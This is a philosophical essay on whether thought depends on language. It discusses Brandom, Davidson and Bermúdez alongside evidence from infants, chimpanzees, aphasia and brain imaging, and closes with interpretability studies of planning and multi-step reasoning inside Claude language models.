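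This account requires some inferences to be good before anyone can state them. Brandom follows Sellars in calling inferences such as "It is raining, so the streets will be wet" "material", meaning that they are good because of the contents of their concepts, such as rain and wetness, and not because of their logical form. Both reject the common view that this inference is incomplete and relies on the unstated premise that if it is raining, the streets will be wet. One argument for their position is that if every inference needed such a premise, adding it would produce an inference that needed another, and so on without end. But this shows only that some inferences need no further premise, and an opponent can say that these are the logical ones.

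Brandom's better argument is that we can define logical validity through material inference but not the other way round. An inference is good because of its logical form if it remains good whatever we substitute for its non-logical words. He also asks what we gain by crediting people with a hidden grasp of logic, if all they can do is tell good inferences from bad ones.

Whether or not this is right about rain and streets, it explains why the causal theories of content had trouble with "if", since we use the word to state an inference. Instrumentalists who prefer Peacocke's account of concepts can say something similar about inferences between judgments, so Brandom's account has an advantage here only over causal theories.

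### Why neither side comes first

Brandom thinks asserting depends on believing because an assertion changes what people take one another to be committed to, and much of this goes unsaid. Tom changed his mind about Nora's claims at the third step, before he said anything. If people uttered sentences but never kept score, they would no more be making assertions than parrots do. Believing depends on asserting because a belief is also a commitment, and its content depends on its role in giving and asking for reasons. Brandom concludes that "to be thinkable or believable in this sense is to be assertible". In *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism*, Brandom (2018) describes the commitments people undertake in making claims as the beliefs they express when they speak sincerely.

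Unlike Dummett, Brandom does not try to describe assertion without mentioning belief, and his account does not require Tom to say anything to himself when he keeps score. The account also applies to lying. If Nora had known that the mushrooms were not chanterelles, she would still have committed herself by saying that they were, and Tom could fairly have held her to it. A particular assertion may be insincere, but people could not make assertions at all if nobody ever relied on them to form beliefs.

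The second dependence is harder to establish than the first. Even if we can assert everything we believe, it doesn't follow that a creature unable to assert anything has no beliefs. An instrumentalist will say that a belief about which mushrooms are edible can guide what an animal eats, whether or not anyone asks the animal for reasons. Brandom's answer to this depends on the claim that only a social practice can separate the inferences a creature ought to make from those it merely tends to make. He does not offer a proof. He doubts that there are decisive arguments for any of the competing orders of explanation in semantics, and suggests judging each order by how well its details work out.

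### Giving reasons and other ways of expressing oneself

Brandom compares language to a city with claims and reasons "downtown". Jokes, poems and the like are suburbs, which depend on contents that people have formed by making claims. Wittgenstein imagined a builder who calls out "Slab!" and an assistant who brings him one, and treated this as a simple language. Brandom denies that it is a language, since neither man says anything that could be a reason.

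Taylor has a wider conception of expression. According to Smith, he starts from the idea that an expression "makes something manifest in an embodiment", which applies to a smile or a painting as well as to a sentence. Expressions can also be right in ways other than being true, as a phrase can be right for a mood. Suppose Ruth's manager had apologised for cancelling her holiday. Brandom could reasonably say that the apology would depend on a claim, for example that the manager had broken his promise, since it is hard to apologise for nothing in particular. But the apology could still go wrong even if every claim in it was true, and Taylor can better explain how.

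Smith describes three further disagreements between Brandom and Taylor. Brandom emphasises what separates concept users from other animals, whereas Taylor thinks our concepts develop out of bodily expression. Taylor adds that expressivism fails if it loses sight of this. He also holds that some works of art give us an understanding that concepts cannot replace. Finally, Brandom thinks the standards for expression come from the participants in the practice, while Taylor leaves open whether some come from elsewhere, such as the natural environment.

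Brandom's narrower conception seems more useful to me for deciding whether thought depends on language, because thoughts are true or false. We may learn something about grief from a painting, but it doesn't commit the painter to anything that another painting could contradict.

### Do inferential roles presuppose content?

Fodor and Lepore (2001), in *Brandom's Burdens*, argue that Brandom explains meaning by something that depends on it.

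1. If a word gets its meaning from inferences, we need to know which ones.
2. The natural answer is those that are good because of what the word means, such as the inference from "dog" to "animal".
3. But if meaning determines which inferences count, they cannot explain meaning.

Brandom includes the inference from lightning to thunder, so he does not give the natural answer. Fodor and Lepore object that thunder follows lightning because of the laws of meteorology, and that nobody knows more than a few of the facts that make such inferences good. They say that if grasping a concept required knowing them all, "only God has any concepts".

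Brandom replies that there are two ways to decide which inferences give a word its meaning. Sellars's way is to count those that would still hold in other circumstances. If the coin in my pocket were copper, it would melt at about 1,083°C, so this inference helps to give "copper" its meaning. The inference from a coin's being in my pocket to its being copper does not, even if every coin there is copper, because a nickel would not become copper if I put it there. On this view, discovering a law of nature changes our concepts. In *Brandom Beleaguered*, Fodor and Lepore (2007) object that whoever discovered the specific gravity of water discovered something about water, not something else. This seems right, although Sellars could say that people acquired a better concept of the same stuff.

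Brandom adopts the other answer, that all the inferences count. This avoids the circle, since he no longer has to pick out a special group by appealing to meaning. The drawback is that anything we believe about mushrooms can affect what we mean by "mushroom".

Fodor and Lepore find another circle in Brandom's model case, the rules for "and". These rules allow the same inferences as Peacocke's account of the concept, from two claims to their conjunction and back. A learner who did not already understand "and" could not learn it from these rules, because they contain it. If she has only a practical ability to make the right inferences, that ability fits any equivalent set of rules, so it does not determine which set she grasps. I think Brandom can accept this. He holds that people draw inferences before they can state them, and equivalent rules for "and" allow the same inferences, so it isn't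 clear why he must choose between them.

Scorekeeping raises a more serious problem. To count Nora as committed to the mushrooms' being chanterelles, Tom must already be able to think about chanterelles. Brandom claims only that we can specify in terms of inference what it takes for words to have both inferential and representational content. He does not claim to build reference out of inferences that exist without it, and he says that nothing can stand in inferential relations unless it also represents something. This is consistent for someone who thinks that neither thought nor language comes first. But it means he has explained how content and scorekeeping fit together, not how either could arise where there was neither.

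Fodor and Lepore also doubt that inferential roles can explain how we understand new sentences, since the role of a sentence does not depend only on the roles of its words. Brandom agrees that it doesn't. For example, we can infer that an apple is red from its being both ripe and a Macintosh, but not from either fact alone. He thinks that this is just a fact about languages and that we still understand new sentences by substituting familiar words in familiar patterns. McCullagh argues in *Do inferential roles compose?* that a theory based on Brandom's idea of substitution can meet even the strict requirement that Fodor and Lepore set.

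### Can two people mean the same thing?

If every inference counts toward meaning, Nora and Tom seem to have meant different things by "chanterelle", since only Tom took gills to rule it out. So when he told her that chanterelles have no gills, he would have changed the subject. Whiting, in *Meaning holism and De Re Ascription*, says that both supporters and critics of such theories usually think the solution is to separate the inferences that determine meaning from the rest. Brandom tries to do without this distinction, and he gives three replies to the problem.

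The first is that people can talk about the same things even if they mean something different by their words. Ernest Rutherford thought that electrons orbit the nucleus, and we can disagree with him because we are talking about the same electrons.

The second is that, contrary to what Locke supposed, understanding someone does not require having a copy of her idea. Suppose you tell me that the animal over there is a deer, and I can see that it is a horse. If you want to shoot a deer, I can predict that you will aim at it and that you will hit a horse. I can keep track of both by saying that you believe of a horse that it is a deer. Brandom compares this shared understanding to a dance that Fred Astaire and Ginger Rogers do together, although he steps forwards when she steps back. Tom did something similar at the third step, when he worked out what followed from Nora's claims given what he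 knew and she did not.

Fodor and Lepore answer that understanding is just your telling me what you have in mind and my understanding what you tell me. They call this a truism, but the two sides disagree about it if it means that you have the thought independently of being able to say it. Their better point is that applying a word to a thing is more than making a sound near it. I can keep track of your claims about the deer only if I know which animal you mean.

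Brandom's third reply is that speakers bind themselves to standards they may not fully know. He compares a claim to a counter in a game, which can have consequences the player hasn't noticed. As he tells Marshall, someone who says a coin is copper is committed to its melting at a certain temperature, whether she knows it or not. So Nora and Tom were answerable to the same standard for "chanterelle", and Nora had a mistaken view of it. This is the most convincing of the three replies, because Nora accepted the correction as a correction of what she had said.

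But something must make this the standard for her word, rather than one that also allows similar mushrooms with gills. If it is the standard because "chanterelle" refers to chanterelles, Brandom has to explain that reference without assuming it. *Brandom's Burdens* raises a related difficulty. If one person thinks we may infer "animal" from "dog" and another thinks we may not, they seem to accept different norms, and Brandom needs a reason to say both are bound by the same norm.

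### How a child joins the practice

Fodor and Lepore also argue that, on Brandom's account, no one could learn a first language. A child cannot find out which norms her community follows by observing, guessing or asking, because all of these involve states with content, which she is supposed to acquire only with language. They assume that, for Brandom, thought gets its content from language. That is closer to Dummett's view than to Brandom's, but the objection doesn't depend on it. A philosopher who puts neither thought nor language first, but thinks that concepts require language, must also deny that the child has beliefs before she speaks.

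They say that Brandom never meets this challenge, but his account suggests a reply. Training of the kind Sellars described could get a child to say "hot" near the stove, but that alone would not distinguish her from the parrot. Her parents, however, treat the word as a claim by replying "Yes, so don't touch" and later asking whether the soup is hot too. The child's first words could then have consequences she doesn't notice, just as a beginner at chess can threaten a queen without noticing because the other player counts her as playing. She gradually learns to keep score herself, for example by protesting when her brother says that the bath is cold. Since understanding comes in degrees, there need not be a moment at which she acquires her first belief.

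But people also talk to parrots as if they were making claims, and parrots never start to keep score, so the child must bring something of her own to these exchanges. When she protests about the bath, she seems to have felt that it was warm and taken her brother to be wrong, and she may well have had some view of the bath before she could express it. Brandom can reply that feeling warmth is not yet believing that the water is warm, because a feeling is not a reason for anything until she can use it as one. That reply would be much harder to defend if children too young to talk could draw conclusions from what they saw and correct mistaken ones.

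## Evidence from infants, animals, aphasia and brain imaging

Psychologists study what children too young to talk notice by measuring how long they look at things. Infants who keep seeing the same kind of event get bored and look away, then look longer again when they notice a change. In *Conceptual precursors to language* (2004), Susan Hespos and Elizabeth Spelke used this method to test whether five-month-olds growing up around English speakers notice a distinction that Korean marks and English does not. Korean speakers describing one thing joining another specify whether the two fit tightly or loosely, whereas English speakers say whether one is in or on the other.

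The Harvard Gazette's *Which comes first, language or thought?* (2004) describes an experiment in which infants watched cylinders going into or onto containers until they lost interest. They started looking again when the fit changed from tight to loose, or the reverse. American college students failed to notice the change. The infants could not have learned the distinction from English, so they made it before they had words for it. Adult English speakers can see it when someone points it out, but they don't attend to it unprompted. Korean speakers do, even when it hinders them. In an experiment reported in *Linguistic Skill and Stimulus-Driven Attention*, people searched a display for an object of a certain colour, and a single loosely fitting object among tightly fitting ones slowed Korean speakers down but not German speakers.

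These infants use how tightly an object fits inside a container to predict how the container will behave when someone moves the object. Such an expectation can turn out to be wrong, so it is closer to a belief than a mere ability to tell things apart. That counts against a reply Davidson could make, that the infants only tell tight from loose, as mice tell cats from trees. The expectation still doesn't meet Brandom's requirement, since nothing in the experiment suggests that the infant treats the tight fit as a reason.

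The evidence that infants reason about alternatives is less clear. *Thinking about possibilities* reports that changes in infants' pupil size suggest that 14-month-olds can represent two mutually exclusive possibilities. Yet children under four often fail to prepare for both. When a ball could drop out of either end of a forked tube, many two-year-olds hold a hand under only one. Perhaps infants understand the alternatives but can't plan for them, or register both but can't reason about how they are related. Many 14-month-olds also understand some words, so even a clear result would be weaker evidence about thought before language than the result with five-month-olds.

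### Chimpanzees that change their minds

*Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that animals correct their own conclusions. The chimpanzees had to work out where a reward was from clues that pointed to different places. A weak clue might be the sound of something moving in a shaken box. 404 Media's *Chimps are capable of human-like rational thought, breakthrough study finds* gives a direct view of the treat as an example of a strong clue. The chimpanzees kept their first belief when the evidence for the alternative was weaker and changed their minds when it was stronger. A formal model of rational belief revision predicted this pattern.

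The last and most complicated of the five experiments makes it less likely that the chimpanzees were just following the most attractive clue. According to Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*, a chimpanzee would hear something bouncing around in one box and assume that it was an apple. The experimenter then took a stone out of that box, and the chimpanzee immediately chose the other one, although the clue pointing to it had seemed weak a moment before. Schleihauf told ScienceAlert that changing one's mind when a reason is defeated is evidence that one is aware of why one holds a belief.

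The choice shows that the chimpanzee no longer treated the noise as a sign of food. But it may have been thinking only about stones and apples. If it thought the stone had made the noise, it no longer had a reason to think there was an apple in that box, and it could reach this point without thinking about its own beliefs or its reasons for them. The experiment therefore provides stronger support for the view that chimpanzees have beliefs and revise them sensibly than for the further claim that they reflect on evidence.

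Even the weaker conclusion is hard to reconcile with Davidson's view that only creatures that interpret speech have beliefs. We can explain the heat-seeking missile in his example without attributing beliefs to it, but nobody has explained the chimpanzees' choices as well without mentioning what they took to be in the boxes. If chimpanzees do have beliefs, language is not essential to belief in general, and thought came before language in evolution as well as in child development.

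### Bermúdez on what wordless creatures can think

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez, in *Thinking Without Words* (2003), offers a theory that fits the more cautious reading of the chimpanzee evidence. He holds that the content of a wordless creature's belief is whatever must be true for the action it causes to get the creature what it wants. If a chimpanzee that wants food opens the second box because of a belief, the belief is roughly that the food is in that box, and it is false if the box is empty. As with the frog and the fly, it is hard to say whether the belief is about food, an apple or something sweet, but the theory allows for truth and falsehood without mentioning language.

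Bermúdez also describes a simple form of inference that doesn't need equivalents of "not" and "if". Suppose a deer has learned that the fox stays away while jackdaws are feeding in a clearing. It sees jackdaws there and goes in to graze. The deer needs only pairs of opposites, such as present and absent, in place of "not", and the expectation that one state of affairs goes with another in place of "if". An animal that stops searching one box after finding food in the other could be reasoning in the same way, without needing the concept of *and* or the idea that one thought follows from another because of its logical form.

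However, he denies that a creature without language can think about thoughts.

1. To think about a thought, for example to ask whether it is true or what supports it, a thinker must be able to consider that thought consciously.
2. She can do this only if the thought has a form that she is able to bring to mind, and that shows how its parts fit together and what follows from it.
3. The inner sentences that Fodor described have the right structure, but we are never conscious of them. We can be conscious of images and maps, but they don't have the right structure.
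4. Sentences of a public language meet both conditions.
5. So only creatures with a language can think about thoughts.

Bermúdez therefore agrees with Davidson that thinking about beliefs requires language, but he does not think that every believer must be able to think about beliefs. On his view, an animal can recognise what another animal sees or is trying to get, but not what it believes. The argument is weakest at the third step, which works only if the list of candidates is complete. One could also doubt the first step. A chimpanzee might be fairly confident that the food is in a box, and become less confident when a clue proves misleading, without ever attending to its own belief. Some philosophers would count this as a basic way of thinking about one's own thinking, though Bermúdez need not.

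### False beliefs in a new sign language

If Bermúdez is right, people who lack words for beliefs should have trouble understanding that someone else is mistaken. Researchers had an unusual chance to test this in Nicaragua, where a sign language began to develop in the late 1970s, when schools brought together deaf children who had previously had only the gestures they used at home. The first group to learn it had few signs for thinking and knowing, and children who came later had more. In 2009, Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas reported a study of fewer than twenty signers from the two groups. The signers completed picture stories about a character with a false belief, a task that required very little language.

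Most of the older signers failed the test, despite being adults with years of social experience, and the younger signers did better. Over the following two years, some of the older signers learned more signs for mental states and also did better on the test. This suggests that language comes first in the development of this ability. With so few people, other differences between the groups could have affected the results, but age or upbringing can't easily explain why the same people improved.

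Infants might still have a simpler version of the ability. In a 2005 experiment, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon found that 15-month-olds looked longer when someone who had not seen a toy move searched for it in its new place, as if they had expected her to search the old one. Later attempts to reproduce this and similar results have had mixed success, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on it.

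A person might also need language to acquire an ability but not to use it. In 2000, Varley and Siegal described a man who could no longer use grammar because of severe aphasia, a loss of language through brain damage. They showed him a familiar container with something unexpected inside. He easily understood that a person who had not looked inside would expect the usual contents. If grammar were constitutive of thoughts about beliefs, he could not have had this one. But he had used language for most of his life and still understood many words, so his case doesn't show that he could have come to think about beliefs without language.

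### Arithmetic after the loss of grammar

Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, studied three men in their late fifties who had severe aphasia after extensive damage to the left side of the brain. All three could match most words to pictures, but none could reliably tell "The man killed the lion" from "The lion killed the man". The researchers gave them arithmetic in which order also matters, such as 59 − 13 and 13 − 59. They also set problems with brackets. Working through 36 ÷ (3 × 2) from left to right and ignoring the brackets gives 24 instead of 6.

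| Task | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching spoken words to pictures (out of 66; guessing gives 16.5) | 60 | 61 | 60 |
| Understanding spoken reversible sentences (out of 100; guessing gives 50) | 49 | 32 | 38 |
| Subtraction in either order (out of 40) | 40 | 35 | 37 |
| Division in either order (out of 40) | 37 | 34 | 38 |
| Problems with brackets (out of 64) | 45 | 52 | 43 |

Only seven of the men's errors on the bracket problems came from ignoring the brackets. S.O., a former university professor, could produce no phrases or clauses in speech or writing, but when asked for ever larger numbers below a limit, he went from 2.9 to 2.99, 2.995, 2.997 and 2.999. The men probably weren't calculating in number words either. S.A. matched spoken numbers between 20 and 100 to the right numeral less than half the time, yet he got 19 out of 20 additions right.

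Varley and colleagues conclude that an adult can calculate without the grammar and vocabulary of a language. They add that number words may be important when children first acquire number concepts, and that grammar might help children learn mathematics. The results are therefore evidence about what happens when someone thinks and about whether grammar is constitutive of arithmetical thought, but not about whether thought develops before language.

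An expressivist can also point out that the men were reading and writing numerals. "36 ÷ (3 × 2) = 6" is true or false, it follows from other equations, and one person can use it to correct another, so by Brandom's standards it looks like a claim. The men had lost most of their ability to express thoughts in English, but they could still express thoughts like this one in numerals, so they are not a counterexample to the view that a thought must be expressible.

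The three men in *Agrammatic but numerate* calculated well, but results from larger groups are more mixed. *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy* reports that, after a stroke, problems with exact numbers closely follow the severity of aphasia, while problems with estimating quantities do not. In *Evaluation of the SWAN Game‐Based Approach to Re‐Building Numeracy Skills in Aphasia*, four participants did well on most tasks of reading, writing and counting numbers, while two with Broca's aphasia did very badly. One explanation is that a stroke often damages neighbouring brain areas together. Another is that most people rely partly on language for exact calculation, although some can manage without it. Both explanations are compatible with the three men's abilities, and a few clear cases are enough to show that grammar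 isn't necessary for calculation.

### Brain imaging and the argument about what language is for

In *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024), Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson combine evidence of this kind with brain imaging. Researchers first find the areas in each person's brain that respond more to language than to a similar task without it. These areas respond strongly to sentences, less to lists of words and less again to made-up words, whether people are listening or reading. When people then do arithmetic, follow a logical argument, read computer code or think about what someone else believes, these areas stay largely inactive and the brain relies mostly on other areas.

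The paper also cites people with aphasia who can plan, reason about causes and find their way around, and people with some genetic disorders who have good language but poor reasoning. Fedorenko and colleagues conclude that language is neither necessary nor sufficient for any form of thought tested so far, though they allow that future research might find an exception.

Some neuroscientists object to the idea of a separate language network. They regard its supposed areas as hubs that coordinate activity across much of the brain, and suspect that subtracting activity in one condition from activity in another and averaging the results hides the activity elsewhere. Fedorenko and two colleagues have published a reply. If the critics are right, inactivity in these areas during arithmetic is weaker evidence that arithmetic doesn't involve language. But the evidence from aphasia would remain, because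 it concerns what people can do, regardless of where language is in the brain.

The imaging results mainly concern what happens while people are thinking, and do not show how they became able to think in these ways. Fedorenko and colleagues point out that language and reasoning already involve separate brain areas in young children, and take this as evidence against the view that children's thinking relies on language. However, the youngest children in whom researchers have clearly identified such areas were about four and had been talking for years. The paper's stronger evidence about development comes from deaf children who grow up with little or no access to a language. The lack of language harms them, and some of their reasoning develops late, but they can still learn mathematics, reason about relations and acquire detailed knowledge of the world. Many such children, like Ballard, invent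 gestures to communicate with their families, and so have some means of expression.

The paper's title also makes a claim about the function of language, and the evidence for it is separate. Languages tend to keep related words close together, which makes sentences easier to produce and understand. In "Alfred said that Zoe gave pizza to monkeys who wanted bananas", the distances between related words add up to 13 in English word order and 15 in Japanese order, but 20 or 22 in two kinds of order that languages rarely use. Chomsky has argued that a system designed for communication would be less ambiguous than language is. Fedorenko and colleagues reply that ambiguity lets speakers reuse short words when the context makes the meaning clear, and that our thoughts don't seem to be ambiguous.

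This evidence supports the view that the demands of communication have shaped languages, but it doesn't follow that thoughts are independent of language. Money is a tool for exchange, and people keep improving it for that purpose, but nobody could want to save a hundred pounds if money didn't exist. Herder and Brandom can agree that language is for communication and still say that it makes some thoughts possible.

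In *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool* (2024), a reply to the paper, Jeffrey Watumull denies that language is for anything. He compares it to art and conjectures that it creates thoughts rather than merely expressing them. He draws on Chomsky's theory of grammar, and followers of Chomsky have a possible answer to the evidence from aphasia. Varley and colleagues themselves consider that a single mechanism might build structures for both sentences and equations, and that their patients' words, but not their numerals, had become disconnected from it. If that mechanism is what Watumull means by language, the three men had not lost it. But a mechanism that works without English words is closer to Fodor's inner language than to anything Herder had in mind, so an instrumentalist could accept it.

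### Where words seem to help

Some experiments suggest that people use language while thinking, even in tasks that don't seem to involve it. In one line of research, on how people find their bearings, an experimenter hides an object in a corner of a rectangular room and then turns the participant around until she is disoriented. If all the walls are white, two opposite corners look the same, because each has, say, a long wall on its left. If one wall is coloured, the participant can use it to tell the corners apart. As *The hippocampus is not a geometric module* explains, early studies found that rats and young children relied heavily on the shape of the room and seemed to ignore cues such as wall colour, while adults used both.

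Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson (1999), in *Sources of Flexibility in Human Cognition*, asked adults to do the task while repeating a recorded passage aloud as they heard it. These adults behaved like the children and searched both matching corners. Clapping along to a rhythm did not have this effect. One explanation is that adults combine the two kinds of information in a phrase such as "left of the blue wall", which they can't do while repeating someone else's words.

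Ratliff and Newcombe tried to repeat the first of these experiments in *Human Spatial Reorientation using Dual Task Paradigms*. In a later paper (2008), they reported getting the original result when participants did not know what they would have to do, but not when participants had clear instructions. A spatial task interfered at least as much as repeating speech, and neither interfered in a larger room. Young children also do better in a larger room, and fish can learn to use a coloured wall together with the shape of a tank. *Verbal Shadowing and Visual Interference in Spatial Memory* (Meilinger and Bülthoff, 2013) raises a related doubt about a different memory task, that repeating speech might have interfered just by making people work harder. It now seems unlikely that people need language to combine shape and colour, though they may sometimes use it to remember where they are.

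Language seems to matter more for exact numbers. The Pirahã, who live in the Brazilian Amazon, have no words for exact numbers. In 2008, Michael Frank, Daniel Everett, Fedorenko and Gibson reported that 14 Pirahã adults could match a row of spools of thread one for one with balloons. The adults made many more mistakes when the experimenter hid the spools before they answered, or put the spools into a can one at a time. In 2012, Caleb Everett and Keren Madora reported that people in another Pirahã village made errors even in the simple matching task, and suggested that people in the first village had had some practice with number words.

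A person can put a balloon next to every spool without knowing how many there are, so success at matching doesn't show that the Pirahã can think of exactly seven things. Their difficulty with hidden spools doesn't show that they can't, since they may have understood the task but lacked a way to remember the answer. English speakers had similar difficulties when Frank and his colleagues asked them to repeat words during such tasks. The Pirahã study therefore supports the view that numerical thoughts depend on words no more strongly than it supports Locke's view that words help us to record our thoughts. A 2011 study of four deaf Nicaraguan adults who had no conventional language gives some support to the stronger claim that numerical thoughts depend on words. These adults lived among people who counted and used money, but they did not reliably represent exact numbers above three. However,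 they may have struggled because they lacked a list of symbols for counting, not because they lacked a whole language.

People also differ in how much they talk to themselves silently. Johanne Nedergaard and Gary Lupyan (2024) compared 46 adults who reported little inner speech with 47 who reported a lot. Those with little inner speech did worse at remembering words and at judging whether the names of two pictured things rhymed. They were no worse at switching between tasks, although psychologists had thought people did this by silently prompting themselves. The groups were based on people's reports about their own minds, which may be wrong. But if the reports are roughly right, inner speech helps with some tasks, and many people manage with little of it. These adults can all speak, so their thoughts may still depend on their being able to express them.

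### Claims that experiments can still test

Hamann's slogan that reason is language is false if it means that people think only by using a language, aloud or silently. Dummett's view that judging is inward assertion can be true only if someone who can't form a sentence can make an assertion by other means, such as writing an equation. Sellars used speech only as a model for understanding thought, so his account doesn't depend on which parts of the brain are active while people think.

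Davidson can still deny that the chimpanzees have beliefs, but he would then need to say what a creature without speech would have to do to show that it had one. If nothing could count, his claim rests entirely on his philosophical argument, and the step from having beliefs to having the concept of belief is too weak to support it. Brandom's claim that inferences can be correct or incorrect only within a social practice is equally difficult to test. An opponent can expect the chimpanzee to make the same choice and disagree with him only about whether anything other than our own standards makes it the right one.

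Whether we can test the claim that every thought is expressible depends on what counts as expression. Infants and chimpanzees are already strong evidence against the claim if only sentences count, but no experiment could provide evidence against it if anything a creature does counts. Bar-On's proposal that an animal can think only what it could communicate falls between these and makes a prediction. A chimpanzee that has seen the stone might be able to direct a companion to the other box, but it is much less clear that it could convey that the noise was misleading. If further experiments showed that the chimpanzee had worked this out but could not convey it, Bar-On would have to give up her proposal or deny that what the chimpanzee had worked out was a thought.

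More limited claims are easier to test. An expressivist might say that language is constitutive of thoughts about exact numbers, other people's mistakes or a promise for next Sunday. Researchers can look for these thoughts in people who have had little or no language, then test the same people again as they learn a language, as Pyers and Senghas did. But an improvement would show only that language helps people to acquire such thoughts. To find out whether the thoughts still depend on language afterwards, researchers would need people who had lost every way of expressing them. The three men who could no longer put a sentence together don't meet that condition, because they could still write down their sums.

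## What happens inside a language model before it produces a word

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. Researchers can record every number it computes on the way to a word, change some of them and let it continue. This is something like observing a person's thoughts before she speaks, which psychologists can rarely do, and replacing one idea with another to see what she says instead, which they can't do at all.

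A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and revises these lists in a series of steps called layers. In each layer, one component brings in information from earlier tokens, so the list for "bank" can reflect an earlier mention of a river, and another component works on each list separately. These changing lists are the model's internal states. After the final layer, the model uses the last token's list to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The door is", it might give "locked" 20 per cent, "open" 15 per cent and "purple" almost nothing. A program picks one token, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Models that write out reasoning before they answer produce that reasoning in the same way.

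Training adjusts the network to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next, but nobody specifies what it should compute to get there. Whether it computes anything about later words before producing the next one is a question about whether thought comes before words within a single episode. Neither answer would show that thought can develop before language, since the model acquired its internal states by training on text.

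### Carrying information and using it

Suppose a researcher can tell from a model's internal state that the animal in a riddle is a spider. The state then carries information about the animal, but the model may not use it, just as a tree does not use the information about its age in its rings. To show that the model uses the state, researchers have to change the state and see whether the output changes to match.

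Even a state that the model uses need not be a thought. A thermostat's state turns the heating on, but the thermostat does not judge that the room is cold. Davidson, Brandom and their opponents disagree about what more a thought requires, and experiments on models can't settle that disagreement by themselves.

### Choosing the rhyme before writing the line

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company released in October 2024. Single neurons in such a model respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network to imitate the model using 30 million "features", many of which respond to something recognisable, such as Texas. They used this network to form hypotheses about which features affect which others, then tested these hypotheses by strengthening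 or weakening features in the original model.

In the main example, the model completes a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with the line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model's features suggest that it looked for a rhyme before it reached the last word, rather than improvising until then.

1. The "it" at the end of the first line activates features for words that rhyme with it.
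2. At the line break, before the model has produced any of the second line, these features activate others for words that could end it, including "rabbit" and "habit".
3. The "rabbit" features activate features for comparisons, which help to produce the word "like".
4. At the end of the line, the "rabbit" features make "rabbit" itself more probable.

When the researchers weakened the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". They also weakened the features for both words and added one for "green", which they had found in another poem. This changed the last word only if they did it at the line break. When they added "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the added word 70 per cent of the time. For example, the model had originally followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light" with "Illuminating the peaceful night".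 With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but doesn't rhyme.

This is good evidence that the model uses the state at the line break, because the words in between changed to suit the new ending. But what the state settles in advance seems to be a word, and Wittgenstein could say that someone can intend a word in advance because he speaks the language. When the researchers added the "rabbit" feature in another poem, the model continued with "Soft and slow like a timid hare". This hints that the feature concerns the animal as well as the word, but a single line is weak evidence. The researchers also found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Perhaps their method missed such features in the rest, or perhaps the model doesn't always plan.

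### The unstated step between Dallas and Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would probably think of Texas first, but a model might have memorised that Dallas and Austin go together in sentences like this. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When they weakened the Dallas features, the model output other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a question about Oakland, it output "Sacramento".

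If the model had only memorised the pair, replacing Texas with California should not have produced California's capital. The model therefore uses something about Texas that appears in neither the question nor the answer. But the researchers also found direct connections from Dallas to Austin that bypass Texas, so both explanations are partly right.

### Opposites in English, French and Chinese

The researchers also asked the model for the opposite of "small" in three languages. Much of the computation was the same each time. Some features represented the size, some the task of finding an opposite, and others the language. Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active in all three languages, though only 10 were important enough to appear in the simplified diagrams for all three.

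The researchers could change each group separately. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English question, the model gave a synonym in whichever language it was being asked in. When they replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", it gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. When they replaced the features for one language with those for another, it gave the same answer in the new language. To replace opposites with synonyms, they had to raise the synonym features to six times their normal activity, so the experiment is better evidence of what the features can do than of what they ordinarily do.

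In longer texts and their translations, the same features were often active in the middle layers, while the first and last layers were more specific to one language. The overlap was greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model. This looks a little like Fodor's inner language, with English, French and Chinese as different ways to express it. However, the shared features are more closely connected to English words, and the model learned all of them from text. A state that doesn't depend on any particular language may still depend on having learned some language, as Ballard's early thoughts may have depended on his gestures.

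### Reading the words a model is ready to say

Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the inputs they tried, and that the examples they published are successes. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used a simpler method on newer models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They looked for internal states that would make the model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. They call their method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical table that records how small changes in one set of numbers affect another. For each layer, they computed

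J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for t′ ≥ t

Here h(t) is the internal state at token t in that layer, and h_final(t′) is the state in the last layer at the same token or a later one. The average covers a thousand texts. A state might lead to the word "orange" in one text because of something peculiar to that text, and averaging removes such effects. To read a state h, they computed

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

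Multiplying the state h by J estimates its usual effect on the last layer. The model's own table W turns this estimate into a score for every token, and "norm" and "softmax" rescale the numbers so that the results add up to 1. This produces a ranked list of the words that the state disposes the model to say.

When Sonnet 4.5 reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers includes "spider", a word the model never writes. When the researchers swapped the part of the state that stands for "spider" with the part for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this with 50 two-step questions, choosing the substitute at random from the same category. The answer changed to match the substitute 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

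The method also worked for a rhyme. After "The soldier marched into the night", Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight", and "fight" was on the list before the model began the line. When the researchers replaced it with "light", the line ended in "morning light". For the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers of Opus 4.5.

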